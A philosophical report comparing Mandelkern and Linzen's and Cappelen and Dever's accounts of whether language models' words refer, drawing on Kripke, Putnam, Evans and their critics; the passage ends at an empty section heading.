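# Mandelkern and Linzen compared with Cappelen and Dever on whether language models' words refer

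## What makes a word refer to something

Reference is the relation between a word and the thing or kind it stands for. The name "Aristotle" refers to a Greek philosopher, and the word "elm" refers to a kind of tree. Language models are systems trained to predict text, which they can then generate. This report compares two answers to the question of whether the words they generate refer to anything. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that existing theories of reference give some reason to say yes, since the text a model learns from already has a history connecting it to the world. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, start from the same family of theories but hold that philosophers built them around human beings and must revise them to fit machines. Both pairs draw on work that Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam did around 1970.

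The name "Aristotle" refers to Aristotle, which is a fact about its semantics. Metasemantics is the study of what makes words and other signs have the contents they have, including what makes "Aristotle" refer to him rather than to Plato or to nobody. A philosopher can settle the semantics of names and leave the metasemantics open. John Stuart Mill held that a name's meaning is simply its bearer, and Ruth Barcan Marcus later compared names to tags, but neither claim explains what ties a particular name to a particular person. Cappelen and Dever use the example of the Japanese emperor Kanmu, who lived more than a thousand years ago, to show how odd this tie is. A reader who has never heard of him can come across his name in one sentence and use it to talk about him in the next.

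A name can also stand for one person while its user has another in mind. Suppose two men see Smith raking leaves in the distance and mistake him for Jones. One asks, "What is Jones doing?" and the other answers, "Raking the leaves." The name "Jones" still refers to Jones, although in some sense the two men are talking about Smith. Philosophers distinguish word reference, which is what the produced word stands for, from speaker reference, which is what its producer means to pick out with it. Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether "Aristotle" in a model's output has word reference to Aristotle, and leave aside whether the model itself refers to him.

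### The descriptive view and its troubles

For much of the twentieth century, the leading metasemantic theory, which goes back to Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, held that a speaker associates each name with a description that fits exactly one thing, and that the name, as she uses it, refers to that thing. Her own beliefs therefore determine what the name refers to. This is a natural view, since someone asked whom she means by "Napoleon" will probably mention the emperor of the French who lost at Waterloo. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003), two friends both know two men called Boris, one of them a former British prime minister. If one friend remarks that Boris likes to party and the other asks which Boris, the reply "the former prime minister" seems to answer the question.

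Descriptions also explain how an identity statement can be informative. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" are names for the evening star and the morning star, which are both Venus. If a name contributed only its bearer to the meaning of a sentence, "Hesperus is Phosphorus" would be as uninformative as "Venus is Venus", yet people had to discover it. If each name has a different description associated with it, what they discovered is that the same object fits both descriptions.

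John Searle and others later loosened the theory by replacing the single description with a cluster, so that a name refers to whatever satisfies enough of what the speaker believes about its bearer. A more modest version drops the claim that descriptions give a name's meaning and keeps only the claim that they fix whom it stands for. This remaining claim is purely metasemantic, and Kripke targeted it in *Naming and Necessity* with examples that persuaded many philosophers to give up the descriptive view.

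In some of his examples, speakers know little about the person they name. Most people who use the name "Cicero" think only of a famous Roman orator, without supposing that Rome had just one. An ordinary person asked about the physicist Richard Feynman may say that he is a physicist or something. Nothing the speaker believes distinguishes Feynman from Murray Gell-Mann, another leading physicist of the day, but the speaker still uses "Feynman" as a name for Feynman. Other people have a description that fits only one person, but their explanation of it is circular. They say that Einstein is the man who discovered relativity, and that relativity is Einstein's theory.

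Other examples involve mistaken beliefs. Suppose that all someone knows about Kurt Gödel is that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, but that a man named Schmidt actually did the work and his friend Gödel got hold of the manuscript. On the descriptive view, when she says "Gödel" she refers to Schmidt. Kripke thought this was plainly wrong, because she is referring to Gödel and has a false belief about him. The Schmidt story is fiction, but there are similar real cases. Many people know Giuseppe Peano only as the discoverer of certain axioms for the natural numbers. Kripke had heard that Richard Dedekind found them first, and that Peano credited him in a footnote that everyone ignored. People who repeat the mistake have a false belief about Peano rather than a true one about Dedekind.

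Changing the description to "the man to whom people commonly attribute the proof" does not save the theory if every speaker means this by "Gödel", because the description is then circular and nobody has said who the man is. P. F. Strawson suggested that a speaker can rely on another person's reference, as in "the man Jones calls Gödel". This requires the speaker to know where she got the name, and people forget or misremember. Kripke imagined a speaker who learned "Cicero" from people talking about the orator but later thinks he learned it from Jones, who uses it as the name of a German spy. On Strawson's account, the speaker now refers to the spy. Kripke held that he still refers to the orator, because reference depends on how the name actually reached him, whatever he believes about it.

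These arguments rest on judgments about whom people are talking about in described situations, and a defender of descriptions can still reply. Strawson also allowed a group to pool its experts' descriptions, which accounts for the Feynman case. But speakers may then have no special authority on whom they mean. Kripke granted that descriptions sometimes fix reference, as when the London police used "Jack the Ripper" for whoever had committed certain murders. His cases undermine the general claim that each speaker's own beliefs determine the referent, which would make it hard for the words of a machine with no beliefs, or with false ones, to refer.

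### Naming, transmission and the aardvark

Kripke offered what he called a better picture of how names refer, and he was careful not to call it a theory. A name begins with an initial "baptism", such as when parents name a baby or someone points to a star and calls it Alpha Centauri. A description can also fix what the name refers to. Kripke thought Neptune might have been named this way, before anyone had seen it, as the planet responsible for certain disturbances in other planets' orbits. The name then passes from speaker to speaker, as when the parents talk about the child to their friends and the friends talk to others. Someone who uses the name later, perhaps centuries later, may not know where she picked it up and may believe hardly anything true about its bearer. She still refers to him, because a chain of communication leads from him to her. Philosophers call this reference borrowing,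 which means coming to refer with a word by picking it up from others who already refer with it.

Kripke added a condition on which causal chains preserve reference. A person who receives a name must intend, when she learns it, to use it with the same reference as the person she heard it from. In his example, he hears the name "Napoleon" and decides that it would be a nice name for his pet aardvark. His use of the name is causally connected to the Emperor of the French, since he got it from people who were talking about the emperor. But it refers to the aardvark, because he did not intend to keep the old reference and made a new baptism instead. If his friends learn the aardvark's name from him, their use has the same causal connection to the emperor, but when they ask whether Napoleon has eaten, they are asking about the aardvark.

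The condition is easy to meet. As the Cicero case shows, the receiver need not know much about the bearer or remember who taught her the name, but she must intend to keep its reference. Kripke explained reference mostly by the history of the name rather than by what is in the speaker's mind, yet he still required this intention each time the name is passed on. He acknowledged that his outline takes the idea of such an intention as given. This matters a good deal for language models, though hardly for human beings, because nearly everyone who learns a name has the intention without trying. Philosophers now dispute whether borrowing a reference needs any such deference to other speakers.

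Kripke doubted that his conditions were sufficient. He described a teacher who wants to tell a class that somebody squared the circle, picks the name "George Smith" arbitrarily, and happens to have a neighbour with that name. There is a causal path from the neighbour to the pupils, but Kripke was inclined to think that the pupils don't now have a false belief about the neighbour, though he said he wasn't sure.

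### Twin Earth, elms and beeches

Words for kinds of things raise the same problem as names. In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), Hilary Putnam attacked two assumptions that philosophers had long held together. The first was that knowing what a word means is just being in a certain psychological state. The second was that a word's meaning determines its extension, the set of things the word is true of. If both hold, two people in exactly the same psychological state can't differ in what their words apply to.

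Putnam's counterexample is a planet called Twin Earth, which is almost exactly like Earth. Its inhabitants speak something like English and use "water" for the liquid in their lakes, which looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst. But the liquid is not H2O. It has a long, complicated chemical formula that Putnam shortened to XYZ. In 1750, chemists on both planets were still unable to tell the two liquids apart. Putnam imagined a typical English speaker on Earth at that time, Oscar1, and a counterpart on Twin Earth, Oscar2, who matches him in every thought and feeling. He argued that Oscar1's word "water" applies to H2O and Oscar2's to XYZ. Since nothing in their heads differs, the difference in what the word applies to must come from their surroundings.

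Putnam argued that "water" already excluded XYZ in 1750, rather than covering both liquids until chemistry narrowed it. On his account, when someone points at a glass and says "this is water", she means the word to cover whatever is the same liquid as most of what she and her fellow speakers call "water". Finding out what counts as the same liquid can take any amount of research. An Earth speaker of 1750 who called a glass of XYZ "water" would therefore have been making a mistake that nobody could yet detect.

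Putnam also used an everyday example. He said that he could not tell an elm from a beech and that his concepts of the two trees were exactly the same. Yet his word "elm" applied to elms and his word "beech" to beeches, so if he had pointed to an elm and called it a beech, he would have said something false. He explained this by the "division of linguistic labor". Many people buy, wear and talk about gold, but only a few can test whether a ring is made of it, and the rest can rely on those few. The extension of such a word is fixed by the state of the whole linguistic community, not by what an ordinary speaker acquires when she learns the word.

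The two examples support different claims. There were no experts on water in 1750, so Oscar1 had nobody to rely on, and Twin Earth is meant to show that a speaker's physical surroundings help to fix what her words refer to. The elm and beech example is meant to show that other speakers help to fix it. Externalism is the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the user's mind, such as the word's history. As Cappelen and Dever point out, an externalist can allow that a speaker's internal state also helps to fix what her words refer to, and Kripke's intention condition is an example.

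### The grounding objection to language models

Mandelkern and Linzen use the sentence "Apples are fruits" to set out the grounding objection to the view that language models' words refer, which they then try to answer. A model trained on language alone has received only strings of symbols. It has never seen, touched or tasted an apple and can't sort apples from oranges. But the form of a string, the way its symbols follow one another, does not fix what the string stands for. The word "boot" names footwear in Canada and may name the storage space of a car in Britain, and people could have used it for anything. If a model has only form, and form does not fix reference, then the model's words cannot refer.

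The worry is older than language models. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, traces it back through Stevan Harnad's "symbol grounding problem" of 1990 to John Searle's 1980 argument that manipulating symbols does not amount to understanding them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) defend a current version in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that models trained purely on text have no information about the things words refer to and so can't form the intention to refer to them. Without such intentions, in their view, a model's output has no meaning. This argument is harder for an externalist to dismiss than the simpler point about form, because it depends on the speaker's intentions, and Kripke's account of reference also includes an intention.

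Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on form has no way to learn meaning, which they define as the relation between expressions and the communicative intents that people use them to evoke. People often cite the paper for the grounding objection, but its argument is a different one, about learning. They imagine an octopus that taps an underwater cable between two stranded English speakers and becomes very good at predicting their messages. Then it cuts the cable and poses as one of them. It can manage small talk. When the other speaker sends instructions for a coconut catapult she has invented and asks for suggestions, it can get away with "Cool idea, great job!" without knowing what "coconut" refers to. It fails when a bear chases her and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, because a useful answer requires matching words to real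 things.

Whether a word refers when a system produces it is a separate question from whether the system has learned what the word means, and Mandelkern and Linzen address only the question about reference. Putnam could not have picked out an elm, but his word "elm" still referred to elms, and someone who knows almost nothing about Feynman can still refer to him by name. So even if Bender and Koller are right that their octopus hasn't learned what words mean, "coconut" in its messages could still refer to coconuts. Rhee remarks that fluent writing alone is also not enough to establish whether a model's words refer.

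The objection as stated applies to models trained only on text, but developers now train many models on images and the results of actions as well. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give ChatGPT and Gemini as their examples, and the description "trained on purely textual data" was already out of date for both in 2025. Bender and Koller expressly allow that a system might learn some meaning from text combined with perceptual data. The text-only model is therefore the hardest case for someone who thinks that models' words refer. If its words can refer, lack of contact with the world is no obstacle for the others. Training on images would not remove the problem in every case. No camera recorded Aristotle, so a model trained on photographs as well as text still depends on what people have written and made for its connection to him, just as its users do.

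## Mandelkern and Linzen: existing theories of reference can cover language models

Matthew Mandelkern is a philosopher of language at New York University, and Tal Linzen works there in linguistics and data science. Their ten-page article appeared in *Computational Linguistics* in September 2024. They wrote it to introduce Kripke's and Putnam's arguments to people who build and study language models. They think these arguments apply to models largely unchanged, and they disagree with Cappelen and Dever on this point.

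### The ants and Luke

The article opens with an example adapted from Putnam. At a picnic, ants moving through the sand happen to form a pattern that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". At the same time, Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends a text message with the same sentence. Luke has said something false, because Gödel proved this, not Peano, but the ants have not said anything. Someone can read their trail as a sentence, as people once read an eagle's flight as an omen, but then the meaning comes from the reader.

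Luke's message is false, and the judgment that he is wrong about Peano is evidence that his word "Peano" refers to Peano. If it referred to Gödel, the message would be true, and if it referred to nobody, there would be no one for him to be wrong about.

Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether the same sentence, when a language model produces it, is more like the ants' trail or Luke's text. Their question is only about word reference, and they use "word" for any instance of a string of symbols, whether or not it means anything. Some philosophers hold that a mark counts as a particular word partly because of what its producer intended. On that usage, a model without intentions would not produce words at all. With Mandelkern and Linzen's definition, everyone can agree that models output words and still argue about whether the words refer.

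Whether models' words refer affects how people can criticise what models write. Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the referential capacity of language models*, reject most of Mandelkern and Linzen's reasoning but agree that the question is important. They imagine a model writing a biography of Peano that gets some things right and others wrong. If "Peano" in the biography refers to no one, then strictly speaking its errors are not false statements about him, and each reader has to supply the subject. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, make a similar point about "hallucinations", such as invented quotations. Anyone who complains that a chatbot made up a source assumes that its words could have picked out a real one. Neither point proves that models' words refer. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that readers are in effect pretending that a competent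 speaker wrote the text, and that they can often learn things this way.

### From Luke's message to a model's output

Luke first hears of Peano in a one-sentence article that reads "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Gödel proved this, so Luke's only substantive belief about Peano is false and describes Gödel instead. Luke also has some trivial beliefs, such as that the people around him call this man "Peano". He might also guess that Peano's contemporaries called him that, but even this could be wrong. Borrowing from Kripke, Mandelkern and Linzen suppose that everyone at the time called both men "Georg Kreisel" and that they got their present names later. Luke would still be referring to Peano in that case.

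The argument then runs as follows:

1. Luke's "Peano" refers to Peano, although Luke has no true substantive beliefs about him, has never had any contact with him and could not tell him from Gödel.
2. What explains this is the history of the word. Luke's use of it traces back, through other people's uses, to Peano and not to Gödel.
3. The text that a language model learns from consists of words with histories of this kind.
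4. So if the model's use of "Peano" is linked to that history in the right way, its "Peano" refers to Peano too.

This answers the grounding objection, which assumed that a model receives nothing but form. A model receives strings of symbols, but people have already used those strings to refer to things. The model has no access to this history, but neither does Luke. He wrongly thinks the name leads back to whoever proved the incompleteness theorem, yet his word still refers to Peano.

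Baggio and Murphy object to the argument by imagining a model trained only on photographs of ant trails that accidentally spell English sentences. Suppose it becomes as fluent as a model trained on Wikipedia. They think it is obvious that nothing philosophically interesting would follow. But Mandelkern and Linzen can agree that its words don't refer, since no trail in its training data has a history leading back to Peano. The case illustrates their view, because the two models could produce exactly the same sentences and only the words of the one trained on human writing would have a claim to refer.

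The model trained on ant trails does pose a problem for Mandelkern and Linzen's evidence that real models are like Luke. Whether a model's words refer depends on whether the model is linked to the words' history in the right way. Their main reason for thinking real models have this link is that systems such as ChatGPT converse in apparently ordinary ways, as members of our speech community do. But the model trained on ant trails would do that too. Fluent conversation may be fair evidence of the right kind of link when nothing else could easily explain it, but the link can't consist in conversing fluently.

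Mandelkern and Linzen call this evidence only prima facie and make "no claim to a decisive argument" that models' words refer. They remove one reason for denying that the words refer, but their conclusion is conditional because they leave open whether a model must have certain intentions, or belong to a speech community, before it can use a word with its established reference. Other externalists have reached different verdicts. By Mandelkern and Linzen's account, Patrick Butlin argued in 2021 that externalism supports reference for chatbots but not for language models. In 2006 David DeVault, Iris Oved and Matthew Stone argued that it did not support reference for the language software of the time, though in principle it could. Twenty years later, Stone thinks that chatbots do produce meaningful language.

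### Earlier and more confident drafts

Mandelkern and Linzen became more cautious as they revised the article. Their first draft, from August 2023, was titled *Do Language Models Refer?*, and they answered that models probably do. In a revised draft from 2024, they said that Luke's word refers because reading one line about Peano made him part of a linguistic community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. The key question about a model was whether it belongs to such a community. In the published version, Luke's word refers because his use of it traces back to Peano, and the key question is whether a model's use does so through the right kind of chain, though they return to the speech community in the conclusion. They also made smaller changes in the same direction, such as saying that chatbots look "closer" to Luke than to the ants instead of "much closer".

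Some of their critics appear to have worked from the drafts. Hattiangadi and Schoubye cite the 2024 article, but they describe Luke as a woman named Lucy and quote a statement that models "obviously have the right kind of grounding to refer". Neither Lucy nor the statement is in the published text. Baggio and Murphy quote the phrase "referential contact with the external world", which Mandelkern and Linzen later dropped. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, cite the 2023 draft and take its central question to be whether models "belong to our speech community".

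The basic argument changed little between versions. The statement that Hattiangadi and Schoubye quote continues with a condition, that models are part of a community that uses "Peano" to refer to Peano. The versions differ in how readily Mandelkern and Linzen suggest that models meet this condition. An objection to the argument from history therefore applies to every version. The published version does not claim that models obviously, or even probably, refer, so an objection to that claim does not apply to it.

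### Izzy and the text screen

The article ends with a thought experiment about a person in roughly the position of a language model. Izzy has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. His only contact with the outside world is a screen that displays text and lets him send messages back with his brainwaves. Over time he seems to learn to use it competently. He writes things like "Get me out of here!" and, one day, that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Mandelkern and Linzen expect most people to say that Izzy has joined our speech community and that his "Peano" refers to Peano. If so, a person can refer to things outside the chamber even though only text has ever reached him from there.

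The case is a good objection to the idea that contact through text alone can't be enough for reference. Izzy has had only text, like the models in Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument. Anyone who thinks he can refer to Peano needs another reason to deny that a model can. Hattiangadi and Schoubye offer other reasons, which concern how models process text.

But Izzy differs from a language model in ways that may matter. He has a human brain and wants to get out, and we naturally assume that when he picks up a name from the screen he intends, as Kripke required, to use it for whomever the other writers use it for. Someone who thinks reference depends on this intention can accept everything Mandelkern and Linzen say about Izzy and still deny that a model's words refer. Izzy also learned by exchanging messages with people, whereas a model learns mostly by predicting text that people wrote for one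 another.

### Why "water" does not refer to oxygen

In *Language Models and Externalism*, a reply in the same journal, Ostertag (2025) argues against what he calls naive externalism, the view that a word's natural history grounds its reference independently of anyone's beliefs or intentions. He acknowledges that Mandelkern and Linzen don't explicitly endorse this view, but he thinks their quick argument for reference depends on it.

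Ostertag's argument starts from the point that someone who asks why a thing happened usually wants to know why it happened rather than something else. A good answer therefore has to cite something that is present in one case and missing from the other. His example is paresis, a disease that develops only in people with untreated syphilis, and in only about one in ten of them. Suppose that John has paresis and that José and Maryan do not. If John was the only one of the three with untreated syphilis, this explains why he got paresis and they didn't, even though most people with untreated syphilis never get it. If all three had untreated syphilis, John's syphilis would not explain the difference.

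The history of the word "water" explains why it refers to H2O and not to XYZ, the liquid on Putnam's imaginary Twin Earth; H2O is part of that history and XYZ is not. But Ostertag asks why "water" refers to H2O and not to oxygen. Every sample of water that anyone ever pointed at or drank contained oxygen, so oxygen is part of the word's history too, and that history can't explain why the word refers to one and not the other.

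Ostertag tries to repair the account for the externalist. Appealing to people's first use of the word "water" does not help, because oxygen was there too. He then considers whether ordinary speakers defer to chemists, as Putnam thought they defer to experts about elms. But whenever chemists say "water" in the presence of H2O, they are also in the presence of oxygen. Deference would help if chemists said "water" only in the presence of pure H2O, since they don't say it only in the presence of pure oxygen. However, they ask for glasses of drinking water, which is not pure, and they can presumably discuss water in a room that has none.

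So Ostertag limits the rule to what chemists say in scientific communication. A naive externalist then has to explain how everyone else comes to defer to just those uses of "water" and not to a chemist's request for a drink, without appealing to anything speakers believe or can recognise. Chemists' scientific use of the word varies too. Ostertag cites Michael Weisberg, a philosopher of science, who notes that a chemist asking for more warm water to heat a reaction will accept the normal mix of isotopes. In an experiment sensitive to isotopes, her colleagues would take the same request differently.

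An externalist could reply that "Why does 'water' refer to H2O?" is a complete question, and that its answer needn't also explain why the word refers to H2O rather than to something else. Ostertag answers that tracing the word back to H2O doesn't explain much once everyone agrees that it also traces back to oxygen. That seems right, and if a word's natural history is just a list of the things people were in contact with when they used it, this is a problem for the claim that natural histories ground reference.

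The same problem arises for people, however. English speakers in 1750 had never heard of oxygen, so none of them could have intended to exclude it by name, yet their word "water" did not refer to it. History in this bare sense is not the whole explanation for human speakers, and for models it matters where the rest of the explanation comes in.

Putnam's own account suggests one answer, which is that oxygen is not the same liquid as the stuff speakers were pointing at when they said "water". Ostertag remarks that naive externalism is more austere than anything the founders of externalism proposed. Philosophers call the general difficulty the qua problem, from the Latin for "as". Jutronić (2019), in *The Qua Problem and the Proposed Solutions*, asks what makes a word a name for horses when someone introduces it by pointing at a horse, since the animal also belongs to other natural kinds. Some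 philosophers answer that the person must have a true description in mind, such as "this kind of animal", while others think causal relations can sometimes be enough. Jutronić observes that the problem suggests causal theories ultimately rest on unexplained intentionality, the mind's ability to be directed at things.

If the missing factor is how people thought of water when they fixed the word's use, later speakers may not have to supply it again. In causal-historical theories, as *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* (2021) describes them, the people who fix a term's reference pass on the ability to use it by communicating with it. Luke benefits from somebody else having made "Peano" the name of a man and not of the man's beard. A model could benefit in the same way if it can borrow reference at all, and the oxygen argument doesn't rule that out.

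With this defence, Mandelkern and Linzen can still say that a model needs no beliefs about water. But the history they appeal to has to include what some people had in mind, and they still have to explain how a model borrows a word. Ostertag's conclusion also depends on how borrowing works. He accepts that models' words could refer if models can intend to go along with other speakers, or if borrowing a word doesn't require that intention, but he doubts that either condition holds.

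Mandelkern commented on a draft of Ostertag's paper, but neither he nor Linzen appears to have published a reply. Mandelkern's page in the ACL Anthology, an online archive of computational linguistics papers, doesn't list one.

### Words whose histories help less

Kripke and Putnam built their theories on names such as "Peano" and words for natural kinds such as "water". Baggio and Murphy complain that Mandelkern and Linzen discuss only these kinds of word but don't limit their conclusion to them. Baggio and Murphy accept that every word has a history, but deny that every history leads back to something in the world. In their view, "democracy", "love" and "mathematics" lead back to concepts, which people use to organise what they know, feel and do. "Now" and "here" need a speaker who is somewhere at some time, and Baggio and Murphy ask where a language model is. "Us" and "them" often depend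 on whom the speaker has in mind, and they don't think a model has anyone in mind.

"Democracy" is a difficulty for externalism about people as well as models, since a politician's use of the word may not lead back to anything in the world either. "Here" is a better example of a word that people can use to refer and models perhaps can't. People don't borrow its referent from earlier speakers but learn a rule, roughly that the word refers to the place where the speaker is. When Izzy writes "Get me out of here!", that place is his chamber. A model that runs on computers in several data centres has no obvious location of this kind.

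The case for reference may be stronger for some words that depend on context, because the conversation can supply what they refer to. Stone and Stojnić describe how the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose among her essays, and it told her that it would judge them by "reading them". The natural referent of "them" is her essays, although ChatGPT had not retrieved them. But the surrounding text does not always determine what a word refers to. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give the example "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." Either woman could be wearing the glasses, and they could belong to either. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that only a speaker's intention can settle who is meant.

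Baggio and Murphy are right that the claim needs a limit, and other defenders of reference for models have set one. Lederman and Mahowald count only common and proper nouns as referring. Rhee reports that Koch restricts his own Kripkean argument to proper names and what he calls paradigm terms. Rhee also thinks that a chain of past uses is too thin an account of reference, even for names. It may connect "Paris" to a city in France and to another in Texas, but it does not explain how a model distinguishes them.

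Baggio and Murphy also object on the basis of tokens, the pieces into which a model's software divides text before processing it. GPT-4's software splits "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness", and they argue that such pieces are not the sort of thing that has a history of use. This objection is less convincing, because Luke's phone also converted his message into numbers, and his "Peano" still referred to Peano. However, a phone, unlike a model, only has to deliver the message it was given.

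Baggio and Murphy's most basic disagreement with Mandelkern and Linzen is over whether words refer at all, even when people use them. Baggio and Murphy are internalists, who explain meaning by what goes on in the minds of speakers and hearers. They hold that only people refer, so on their view even the "Peano" in Luke's message does not refer by itself. They would still allow that a model's summary of physics papers is about electrons, in the sense that it has the same subject matter as it would if a person had written it.

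## Cappelen and Dever: theories of reference must be revised for machines

In *Making AI Intelligible*, published three years before Mandelkern and Linzen's article, Cappelen and Dever argued that Kripke's and Putnam's theories have "crippling anthropocentric biases". They thought philosophers had worked out which external facts matter for reference by looking only at human beings, and had mistaken some human peculiarities for requirements.

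### SmartCredit and Lucie

Their main example is a neural network called SmartCredit, which a bank uses to assess loan applicants. Lucie applies for a mortgage, and SmartCredit rates her "high risk". Anyone at the bank would take this to mean that she might well fail to repay the loan. Cappelen and Dever ask what makes the output mean that, and more generally how AI outputs get their contents. In his review for *Philosophical Quarterly*, Nikhil Mahant describes the book as building on the premise that AI outputs seem to have the same contents as the corresponding human ones.

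Describing the network's calculations would explain how SmartCredit arrived at its output, but not why the output is about loans. Suppose a hospital trained another network on patients' records and happened to end up with exactly the same weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what a network computes. Given the same input numbers, the two networks would do the same arithmetic, but one output would be about a borrower and the other about a patient. The case works like Twin Earth, and it supports Cappelen and Dever's decision to look for content in a system's surroundings and history instead of its computations.

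Hattiangadi and Schoubye make a similar observation about language models but draw the opposite conclusion. They point out that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, has no information about whether its numbers encode text, amino acids or the brain activity of a fish. They take this as a reason to doubt that its outputs have meaning. An externalist, however, would not expect to find the meaning inside the network.

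Kripke's account explains reference partly by facts outside the speaker but, taken strictly, it implies that SmartCredit's output does not refer to anything. The account requires an initial naming event, and nobody ever introduced the output as a name for the property of being high risk. It also requires anyone who picks up a word to intend to keep its reference, and SmartCredit has no such intention.

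Cappelen and Dever respond with a method they call anthropocentric abstraction. They take a theory of content that works for people and remove its specifically human features, leaving a general pattern that machines can fit too. For instance, a naming event is one way to first connect a sign to what it stands for. They call this first connection anchoring, and a machine might achieve it in some other way.

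### Anchoring by training

SmartCredit's training takes the place of a baptism. People label the records of earlier borrowers by hand as high risk or not. The network rates the same borrowers, and a scoring rule penalizes the gap between each rating and the label. The training procedure then repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the penalties, until the network gives high ratings mostly to high-risk borrowers. Cappelen and Dever suggest that this process anchors the output to the property of being high risk, without SmartCredit having to intend anything.

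Human language still plays a part, because the people who label the records already use the words "high risk" and are trying to apply them correctly. Suppose they often mislabel reliable borrowers from poor districts as high risk. Training may then have anchored the output either to actual high risk or to whatever the labellers call high risk. If the network rates such a borrower high risk, its rating is false on the first reading and true on the second.

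The choice of scoring rule raises a similar question, which Cappelen and Dever illustrate with two common rules, the Brier score and log loss. Suppose a borrower is high risk, but the network gives "high risk" a probability of only 0.01 and "not high risk" 0.99. The Brier score adds the squared errors for the two labels, so the penalty is 0.99² + 0.99² = 1.9602. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct label, which in base 10 is 2. If the network's output for "high risk" falls to 0.001, the Brier penalty rises only to 1.9960, but the log-loss penalty rises to 3. Log loss penalizes confident errors much more heavily because it has no upper limit, whereas the Brier penalty can never exceed 2.

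The choice between the Brier score and log loss can affect which network training produces. Take ten borrowers who are all high risk. Network A gives nine of them 0.9 and the tenth 0.001, while network B gives all ten 0.6, and the two networks do equally well on everyone else. A does better on the Brier score, with a total penalty of about 2.2 against 3.2 for B, but worse on log loss, with about 3.4 against 2.2. Suppose that the nine have all missed a payment and the tenth has not. A's high ratings then follow missed payments more closely than risk. So the same records and labels can produce networks that respond to different properties, and if an output represents whatever property the trained network responds to, the two networks' outputs represent different things.

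However, both scoring rules give the best expected score to a network whose outputs match the true probabilities, so with enough data and a flexible enough network, the choice between them would not matter. The choice affects content only if content depends on how the network actually turned out rather than on what its trainers intended.

### Choosing the theory that gives interpreters most knowledge

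Cappelen and Dever need a way to choose between possibilities like these and to stop anthropocentric abstraction from removing too much. Their test is to choose the theory of content that would give the most knowledge to the people who interpret the system. This adapts the philosopher Timothy Williamson's proposal that the right interpretation of a speaker is the one on which she knows the most, but uses the interpreter's knowledge instead of the speaker's. If a loan officer who reads SmartCredit's output as a statement about risk regularly learns something true about applicants, that counts in favour of a theory on which the output is about risk.

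This test is attractive partly because it does not rely on judgements about what machines refer to. Most people are sure that Luke, in Mandelkern and Linzen's example, is talking about Peano, but few have firm views about what a credit-rating network refers to, and any views they do have may come from thinking of it as a person.

But the test has to consider how useful the knowledge is, as well as how much of it there is. A loan officer who took "high risk" to mean only that the network had produced a high number would never be wrong, but would learn nothing useful. Hattiangadi and Schoubye raise a more basic doubt. They would also choose the interpretation that benefits readers most, but only as a useful pretence, and they say they don't see what motivates Cappelen and Dever's stronger claim that the outputs really have such meanings.

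The ants from Mandelkern and Linzen's picnic are an easier case for the test than tree rings. If the ants' sentence in the sand happened to be true, a reader who believed it would be right only by luck, and most philosophers don't count that as knowledge. But a forester can learn a tree's age from its rings reliably, not by luck, even though the rings don't refer to years. So a gain in knowledge isn't enough to give something reference. It may still help determine what an output is about, once there are other grounds for thinking it is about something.

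### Names and the many Muhammads

SmartCredit's rating is about Lucie as well as risk, so Cappelen and Dever also need an account of names, and for this they turn from Kripke to Gareth Evans. Evans noticed that a name can change its bearer even when everyone who passes it on intends to keep its reference. "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland and came to name the island through a misunderstanding. If reference followed the chain of speakers back to the name's first use, "Madagascar" would still refer to that part of the mainland. Evans proposed that a name refers to the dominant source of the information people associate with it, which for "Madagascar" is now the island.

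Cappelen and Dever combine this with the idea of a mental file, which holds the information a person takes to be about one thing. A file can be full of errors about Lucie and still be about her, as long as she is the dominant cause of what is in it. In the version for machines, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye quote, a system can denote the dominant causal source of a set of information it received in training, and it doesn't need a mind to do so.

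For Cappelen and Dever, dominance depends partly on interpreters' interests, not only on the number of entries. Suppose a bank mixes up two customers in one file. Most of the entries record Lucie's everyday shopping, but the few about missed payments come from another woman. The missed payments matter most to a lender, which is a reason to say the file is about the other woman. A supermarket with the same file would have a reason to say it is about Lucie. This flexibility helps with difficult cases, but it makes reference depend on who is reading.

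Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are named Muhammad, while a language model has just one vector, or list of numbers, for the name. If no single person is the dominant source of that vector, the name refers to nobody. If a famous boxer is the dominant source, the name refers to him every time, even when the model is used to give another Muhammad his credit score.

The objection assumes that a model keeps a single file for each name. A model starts from the same vector whenever the same piece of text appears, but then changes the vector based on the surrounding words. In a 2019 study of BERT, an early language model, Andy Coenen and colleagues found that the changed vectors for an ambiguous word form separate clusters for its different senses. Mandelkern and Linzen cite this study to argue that "kiwi" can stand for the bird in one sentence and the fruit in another without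 any intention to determine which. If names work in the same way, a model could have several files for "Muhammad", each with its own dominant source, just as a person who knows three Muhammads has three files for one name.

But the BERT study concerned the senses of words, not millions of individuals, and most people called Muhammad probably appear too rarely in a model's training text to have their own cluster. The man asking about his credit score may not appear there at all. Lucie would not appear in SmartCredit's training data either if she first came to the bank after the system was trained. Information that the system receives when someone uses it connects each of them to the output. Cappelen and Dever therefore need a second principle, covering information from use, alongside the one about training data. They could add it without giving up anything else.

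This reply does not answer Hattiangadi and Schoubye's deeper worry that not every effect represents its cause. Even if one boxer is the source of most of what is in a cluster of vectors, it does not follow that the cluster represents him. The dominant source can settle what a representation is about, but something else has to make the cluster a representation in the first place.

### What an output is for

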